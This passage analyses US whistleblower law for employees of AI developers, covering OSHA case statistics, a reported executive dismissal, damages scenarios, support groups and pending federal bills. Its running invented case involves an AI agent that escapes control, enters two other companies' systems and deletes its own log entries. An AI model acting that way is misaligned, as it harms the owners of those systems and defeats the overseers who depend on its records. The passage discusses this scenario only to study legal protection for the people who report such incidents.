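OSHA investigates complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and about two dozen other federal laws. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the basic requirements, asks the employer for its side and lets the employee reply. Interviews and mediation may follow. OSHA has published outcomes under each law for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

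| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

OSHA will almost certainly not rule in an employee's favour. It upheld nine Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in six years. Her chance of getting something is closer to one in five counting settlements, which OSHA treats as positive outcomes. The figures don't include the settlement terms, so a settlement might be two years' pay or only a reference.

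The figures also don't show her chances in court. The 89 employees who moved their Sarbanes-Oxley cases to federal court may have had some of the strongest claims, but the table doesn't record how they fared. It also doesn't separate weak complaints from those filed late or against an employer the law doesn't cover. The figures exclude claims under Dodd-Frank, section 4712 and California law, which don't go through OSHA, and they don't identify AI companies. An employee whose Sarbanes-Oxley complaint OSHA dismisses can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

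OSHA has since had more work and fewer people to do it. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note to employers from the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, reports that the whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when OSHA opened 3,352 cases. OSHA's budget proposal for 2027 would move 38 of the 114 to a new civil rights office, which would take over every complaint that isn't about workplace safety, including those under Sarbanes-Oxley. These make up about 30% of complaints, so the staff would be divided roughly in proportion to the number of complaints, but the new office may take time to work well.

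### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. According to The Wall Street Journal's reporting, summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's “Adult Mode”*, she had opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults and had questioned whether it could keep that material from teenagers and block sexual content involving children.

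OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, though it told the Journal that she had made valuable contributions. It denies that the firing was linked to the issues she raised. Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that she called the allegation "absolutely false". She is not known to have sued, so apparently no court has examined either account.

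If she did sue, she might struggle at the first step. Erotica for adults is generally legal and has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not protect her objection to it. Her warning about children is a more promising basis for a claim, because sexual images of children are illegal. Section 1102.5 could protect what she told a superior if she had reasonable cause to think that OpenAI was breaking a law, but perhaps not if she only feared that it would break one in the future.

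The timing would help her. Sam Altman announced the adult mode in October 2025, so a protected warning she gave between then and her dismissal probably falls within California's 90-day period. But the company could also have received a complaint about her in those weeks, so the timing alone would not show why it dismissed her.

A court would look at when the discrimination complaint was made and who first proposed dismissing her. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the complaint came before her objections, while hers would be much stronger if it came afterwards from someone whose launch she was delaying. The court would also ask whether investigators interviewed her and the witnesses she named, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If OpenAI normally gives a warning for a first complaint, it would have trouble explaining why it dismissed her.

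She could win even if the discrimination allegation had some truth, provided that her protected warning contributed to her dismissal and OpenAI couldn't show that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI could show this without proving every detail of the allegation, if the evidence made it highly probable that the company would have dismissed any executive who faced the same findings.

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That suggests her objections were reasonable, but it is weak evidence of why she lost her job. It may even help OpenAI, because if the other employees who objected kept their jobs, the company can say that it doesn't dismiss people for objecting.

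A court may rule on a similar dispute at another developer. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued in California state court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His allegations are unproven.

### What the tester could recover

The tester earned $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months before she finds a job with similar pay. She loses $450,000 in salary and $2 million in unvested equity. The equity would have vested evenly over the next four years, including $750,000 while she was unemployed. Her lawyers charge $500,000 to take the case through trial.

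The table assumes that she wins and that all three sets of rules apply to her, which would require a listed company and an earlier written report to the SEC. It leaves out interest, tax and legal costs. She couldn't collect the same lost salary under two laws.

| Treatment of the equity | California | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court leaves it out | $450,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
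| It counts what would have vested in the 18 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| It counts all of it | $2.45 million | $2.45 million | $3.65 million |

California law and Sarbanes-Oxley are meant to restore what she lost. Dodd-Frank doubles back pay, which is the pay she would already have received. The Dodd-Frank figure in the last row therefore doubles the salary and the first $750,000 of equity, but counts the remaining $1.25 million once because she would not yet have received it.

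Whether the court counts her equity affects her recovery more than which law she sues under. Without the equity, she would recover about 18% of her $2.45 million loss under Sarbanes-Oxley and only 37% under Dodd-Frank, even with its doubling. She would recover more under Sarbanes-Oxley with 18 months of vesting counted than under Dodd-Frank with none.

Nobody can tell the tester confidently which row applies. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not "wages". Courts can still award them as another kind of damages, and some have. Sayidali and colleagues add that a court may call the value speculative if the company is private. Listed shares would be easier to value because their price is public, but the two sides could still argue over which day's price to use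 and whether she would have stayed long enough to receive them.

The uncertainty affects much of the industry. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also double back pay, but its current text doesn't mention equity.

If she wins, all three sets of rules let her recover reasonable legal fees, though a judge may decide that $500,000 was too much. A settlement may not cover her fees. If she settled for $450,000 and paid her lawyers the full $500,000, she would be $50,000 out of pocket and would also have lost the equity.

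She may also recover damages for emotional distress under California law, and several appeals courts allow them under Sarbanes-Oxley, but Dodd-Frank's list of remedies doesn't include them. California juries can award punitive damages for wrongful termination in violation of public policy if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and a company's lawyers will find this amount the hardest to predict.

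She can't put off filing until she knows which law would let her recover the most, because the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline would pass a year before the end of her 18 months out of work.

### Losses that money does not repair

A foreign employee on an H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. An award three years later doesn't restore her children's school places or her position in the queue for permanent residence. An L-1 worker is in a worse position, because her visa ties her to the company that transferred her. Gitau and colleagues argue that protection has to start when the employee files a complaint, since a visa can lapse before an investigation ends.

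A court order can sometimes come quickly enough to help. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a judge for temporary relief while her case continues, if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge could order the company to keep employing her, though the company might give her little to do. OSHA can also order reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley before the case is over, but it rarely upholds complaints, so she can't count on this.

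A dismissed researcher may find it harder to return to the field than to recover money. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their senior staff know one another. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish someone for a protected report in an earlier job, but an applicant who hears nothing back can't easily prove why. Her former employer's public explanation may also hurt her chances of being hired. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" for the three October 2026 dismissals. That phrase may make other companies wary of those researchers. Some of her work also depends on access to unreleased models, which no award can give her.

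### Where to get help

The tester needs a lawyer who handles both retaliation claims and trade-secret disputes, because the company may countersue. She should ask whether the firm also represents AI companies, what it charges if she loses, and who will track the deadlines. Before taking the case, a lawyer who works for a share of the recovery may want to know how a court will value the tester's equity.

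**The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)** is the most specialised source of help. It connects insiders with legal and financial support, some of it free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' defence. Its Third Opinion service lets an insider anonymously ask questions of independent experts she helps choose, without revealing confidential information. The tester could ask whether an agent that deletes its own log entries is likely to be hiding something. The answer will be general because the experts can't see her logs, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she sent them to AIWI.

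**The National Whistleblower Center** refers people to private lawyers free of charge. The referral doesn't oblige the lawyer to take the case.

**The Government Accountability Project** represents whistleblowers and has decades of experience with federal agencies and Congress. As a nonprofit, it has to choose its cases, so the tester shouldn't let a deadline pass while she waits to hear whether it will take hers.

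The Signals Network supports whistleblowers who decide to speak to the press, according to Encode. That help could be valuable to someone like Frances Haugen, whose story is going to be public anyway. It doesn't remove the legal risk of talking to a journalist, so the tester should discuss that risk with her own lawyer first.

Encode also lists **Psst.org**, which lets people deposit information securely. This may suit someone who has seen something worrying but isn't ready to report it. Before depositing anything confidential, she should ask whether a lawyer will receive it, because the federal trade-secret immunity doesn't extend to a storage service.

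## What the proposed federal laws would change

No general federal law protects people who report dangers at AI companies, so the tester in the invented case relies mainly on California's statutes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also give her a federal claim. No federal proposal to protect AI insiders, including this one, is known to have become law by December 2026.

### Where the proposals stand

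Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In September 2026 he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that objections stopped several bills that way in the Senate's last week before the election campaign, but it doesn't mention this one. The Legal 500 described the Act as still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

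In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, also proposed an amendment on AI whistleblowers to the annual defence authorisation bill. Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote, and the Senate is not known to have adopted this one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to the bill that month, so an insider's lawyer should check the final text.

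The third proposal is Section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The section has the same title as the main section of Grassley's bill, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions that the draft took from existing bipartisan bills.

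The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, but the whistleblower section did not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists nine sections, none about retaliation. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may have thought a second whistleblower bill unnecessary. In September he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

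| Proposal | Protection for insiders | Effect on state AI law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, badly handled dangers or weak security around advanced AI | None stated | Not known to have passed either chamber |
| Grassley–Coons amendment | AI whistleblowers; exact terms unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not known to have been adopted |
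| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Employees who report breaches of federal AI law | The wider draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years | Split up; section 113 left out of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Not known to have left committee |

The table's description of section 113 is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which also notes that, unlike SB 53, the draft would not require companies to tell employees about their rights or offer an anonymous internal channel. Grassley's bill would not require these measures either.

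### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so a product engineer at a frontier developer would have the same rights as a safety researcher. It would apply to any business that pays such workers, regardless of its revenue or computing power.

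The proposed laws would cover reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about Chinese espionage would probably have met this definition, which doesn't require a prediction of deaths or damage. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety.

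The bill would protect reports to the U.S. Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, and "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". Sarbanes-Oxley limits a similar phrase to "Federal" agencies and this bill doesn't, so a report to California's Attorney General would probably count. The bill would also protect reports within the company to a supervisor or to a colleague who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

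No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not require an employee to go through arbitration before seeking relief. An employee who won would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and reasonable legal fees.

Under the bill, an employee could sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The bill doesn't say whether the earlier or later of the first two deadlines applies. Gitau and colleagues assume the later, and they are probably right, because the ten-year limit would never matter if the earlier one applied.

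But an employee can't go straight to court. She must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days for a final decision. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, but it adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on The Legal 500's description of a "six-year timeframe" could miss that deadline and lose her federal claim.

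### Dangers and the company's response

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say no other federal whistleblower law uses them. The words might require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost anything it had done, such as holding a meeting or adding a weak filter.

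The phrase could also leave an employee's first warning unprotected. When the tester sent her manager the memo about the agent's intrusion, the company hadn't yet had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill would protect her later complaint about being told to drop the matter, but not that first memo. A court might still protect the memo, since the bill is plainly meant to cover internal reports, but she couldn't be sure of that when she wrote it.

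An employer could fairly argue for keeping the words so that the law covers only dangers the company has neglected. Frontier developers study dangerous capabilities deliberately, and a model that can help with a biological weapon is a substantial danger even if the company has restricted access to it. However, a company that has handled a danger well loses little when an employee reports it in confidence. Congress could address most of the employer's concern by letting officials consider the company's response when they decide whether to act, without making the employee's protection depend on it.

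### Breaches of state law

The bill's first type of "AI violation" covers only federal law, while most of the specific duties on frontier developers come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A contractor in San Francisco who reported that a developer had ignored its published safety framework would have no clear protection under SB 53, and none under this part of the bill. Gitau and colleagues would add breaches of state AI laws. They point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, refers to any law without distinguishing federal from state.

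The amendment's proponents concede that it would create legal complications. Federal judges would have to interpret new state statutes to decide whether an employee's belief was reasonable. California employees can already report breaches of those statutes under section 1102.5, so the amendment would mainly help contractors, and employees in states with weaker general laws.

The bill also wouldn't clearly protect someone who refuses an illegal order or helps a colleague make a disclosure. If the tester had asked a colleague to explain the logs, the bill would protect the colleague for assisting an official investigation but perhaps not for helping her before one began.

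### Evaluators, equity and silence

**Outside evaluators** would often have no claim against the developer whose models they test. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and some evaluation groups test models under unpaid partnerships. If a developer cut off such a group's access because one of its researchers had written to a senator, the researcher would still have her job, but the group would have no remedy. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone, including organisations, who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

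Developers could answer that they give evaluators access voluntarily. If ending that access might lead to a lawsuit, they may grant less of it, or none to the groups most likely to complain. This risk is serious because no federal law requires developers to give evaluators access. A narrower rule could bar a developer from ending an agreement early because of a protected report but still let it decline to renew.

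Equity is missing from the text, although it may be half or more of an employee's pay. A court could still award it as compensatory damages or as another "appropriate remedy". Gitau and colleagues want the law to state that back pay includes equity, so that an employee doesn't have to depend on a judge's interpretation. A company might reply that doubling the paper value of private shares could give her far more than she would ever have received. Congress could avoid that by requiring full compensation for lost equity and doubling only the salary.

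Under the proposed laws, companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against protected reports, but they could still use agreements that appear to forbid such reports. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on these terms, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would cover any wording that an employee could reasonably understand as a restriction, even if the company never enforced it. Employers have a legitimate need for confidentiality agreements, but they could comply fairly cheaply by adding a clear exception for protected reports, as many already do for reports to the SEC.

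The bill contains no fines to enforce the ban, so a company that kept an unlawful clause would risk little until it punished someone. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible.

The proposed laws would not protect **public disclosure**, even if an employee had told Congress about an imminent danger and Congress had done nothing. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting her if official channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, but the Whistleblower Protection Act can already protect a federal employee who goes to the press.

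The best argument against the proposal is that nobody can take back a published secret. Its exception for classified information wouldn't stop an employee from publishing unclassified details of how a model helps with an attack. Congress could accept the proposal and protect public warnings that a danger exists, but exclude technical details that would help someone cause it.

### What employers could object to

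Company lawyers could reasonably worry about **trade secrets**, because an employee could send a model's design to any member of Congress, who would have no general duty to keep it confidential. Supporters can answer that the bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse someone who stole files or sold them to a competitor.

That answer creates a problem for honest employees too, because the federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. The bill calls a poor response to a danger an "AI violation", but it doesn't make that response illegal. If an employee revealed a trade secret while reporting a lawful danger, the company could argue that she had no immunity, so her act was unlawful and the bill didn't protect her. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects. It could also require officials to keep trade secrets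 confidential, which would address much of the employers' concern.

Critics can also fairly object to the bill's **broad definitions**. It defines artificial intelligence to include any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task. It exempts common products such as word processors with AI built in, but it could cover a supermarket that trained its own scheduling program. It also protects reports of any federal violation "committed during" AI development, which might include a dispute about overtime pay. Managers may also not know which of their researchers' disagreements about danger the bill protects.

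Courts have interpreted the words "substantial and specific danger" for decades, which limits how broadly that part of the bill can be read, but those words don't limit the part about breaches of federal law. Restricting the second part to laws on safety, security and fraud would exclude most workplace disputes without affecting the disclosures that the bill's supporters care about.

Employers may also fear **opportunistic claims**. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger first. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and the prospect of double back pay would make settling more expensive. Under the aviation law's procedures, the Labor Department can make an employee pay towards the company's legal fees if her complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, but only up to $1,000.

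A company with good records should still win such a case, and OSHA's figures contain little evidence that weak complaints often succeed, though they can't show how many settlements went to people with weak claims. A higher penalty for proven bad faith would be a reasonable concession, as long as it didn't apply to employees who were merely mistaken.

### What pre-emption could remove

Grassley's bill would not pre-empt, or override, state law, so an employee could use it alongside SB 53. Other federal proposals could remove the state duties whose breach she might want to report.

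In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the broadest proposed limit on state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53's duties stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

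Whistleblower groups have opposed any deal that trades state laws for federal whistleblower protection. In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its coalition partners supported Grassley's bill but warned that, after sweeping pre-emption of state laws, the concerns people report "would no longer be violations of a law." An employee might keep her job, but the official who received her report would have no law to enforce.

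The warning applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which would replace many of the state duties with federal ones. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 is already in force, so a lawyer could argue that its duties aren't new, but Trahan's office names it and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

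Section 9 would preserve general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive too, because it isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. The ban protects covered employees who report either catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. But if those rules became unenforceable, it would protect only reports of catastrophic dangers, which are much harder to show than breaches.

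She could instead use section 1102.5, which covers federal law, to report a breach of the new federal duties. If Congress had also passed Grassley's bill, such a breach would be an "AI violation", and contractors could report it too. The two bills would therefore work far better together than the FRONTIER Act would alone.

The FRONTIER Act could leave a gap between state and federal enforcement. Large developers would have a year after the Act became law to publish and start following a safety framework. But Section 9 has no delayed start, so California might immediately lose the power to enforce its own framework rules. An employee who found in the sixth month that her company was ignoring its framework might not be able to name any law it had broken.

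The federal duties also differ from the state ones, and some would help insiders. The FRONTIER Act treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If the escape of the tester's agent counted as loss of control, her company would have had to report it whether or not the agent had deceived anyone. But Trahan's office doesn't list a general ban on false statements about risk like the one in SB 53, so the tester's lawyer might have to argue that a false transparency report doesn't satisfy the duty to publish one.

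The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's pre-emption and its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no such time limit.

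Technology companies say they need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December event that conflicting state requirements and definitions are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument supports a common form for incident reports better than it supports removing a state's ban on lying about catastrophic risk, because a company can obey such a ban everywhere by telling the truth.

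The sponsors may be moving towards a compromise. A summary that Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If that change reached the final text, SB 53's ban on false statements would have a good chance of surviving.

### The tester's case under the bill

Suppose Congress had passed Grassley's bill as written before the tester saw the logs, and had left California's laws alone.

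| Question | California law today | With the federal bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Would a freelance contractor who saw the logs be protected? | Usually not | Yes, if the developer paid her |
| Would a product engineer? | For a breach of law, but not for a lawful danger | For a breach of federal law or a badly handled danger |
| Must the danger threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage? | Yes, under SB 53 | No, but it must be substantial and specific |
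| Does the false sentence count? | Probably | Only if it may also have broken a federal law |
| Could she write to a senator? | At her own risk | Yes |
| Could the company insist on arbitration? | Usually | Not for the federal claim |
| How long would she have to file? | Probably three years under SB 53 | Probably 90 days for the federal complaint |

The false sentence in the transparency report would be her strongest point in California because it probably violates SB 53. SB 53 is a state law, though, so the sentence would be one of her weaker points under the bill. She would need to argue that it also deceived investors or consumers, which federal law forbids, or use it as evidence that the company responded badly to the intrusion.

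Under the bill, the intrusion itself would help her case more. She could say that an agent had entered two companies' systems, that her managers had told her to drop the matter, and that nobody had warned the victims. The company would reply that it had reasonably blamed a misconfigured network. The strength of her answer would depend on whose systems the agent had entered, as it would under New York's danger test. The bill's protection for reporting security vulnerabilities probably wouldn't help, because nothing suggests that anyone could have stolen the model.

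If the company dismissed her and she won, she would receive double back pay. On the earlier assumptions about her salary and equity, this would range from $900,000 if the court ignored the equity to $3.65 million if it counted all of it. Dodd-Frank would give her the same amounts, but only if she had reported to the SEC. California law would give her about half to two-thirds as much.

The equity amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would make the lowest figure unlikely. If a court treated all her equity as back pay and doubled it, she would receive $4.9 million, twice her total loss.

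She would probably bring both claims. If she had signed an arbitration clause, the California claim might go to a private arbitrator while the federal claim went to the Labor Department and perhaps a jury. She would have to pay for two proceedings. Her lawyer would need to file the federal complaint within three months of her dismissal.
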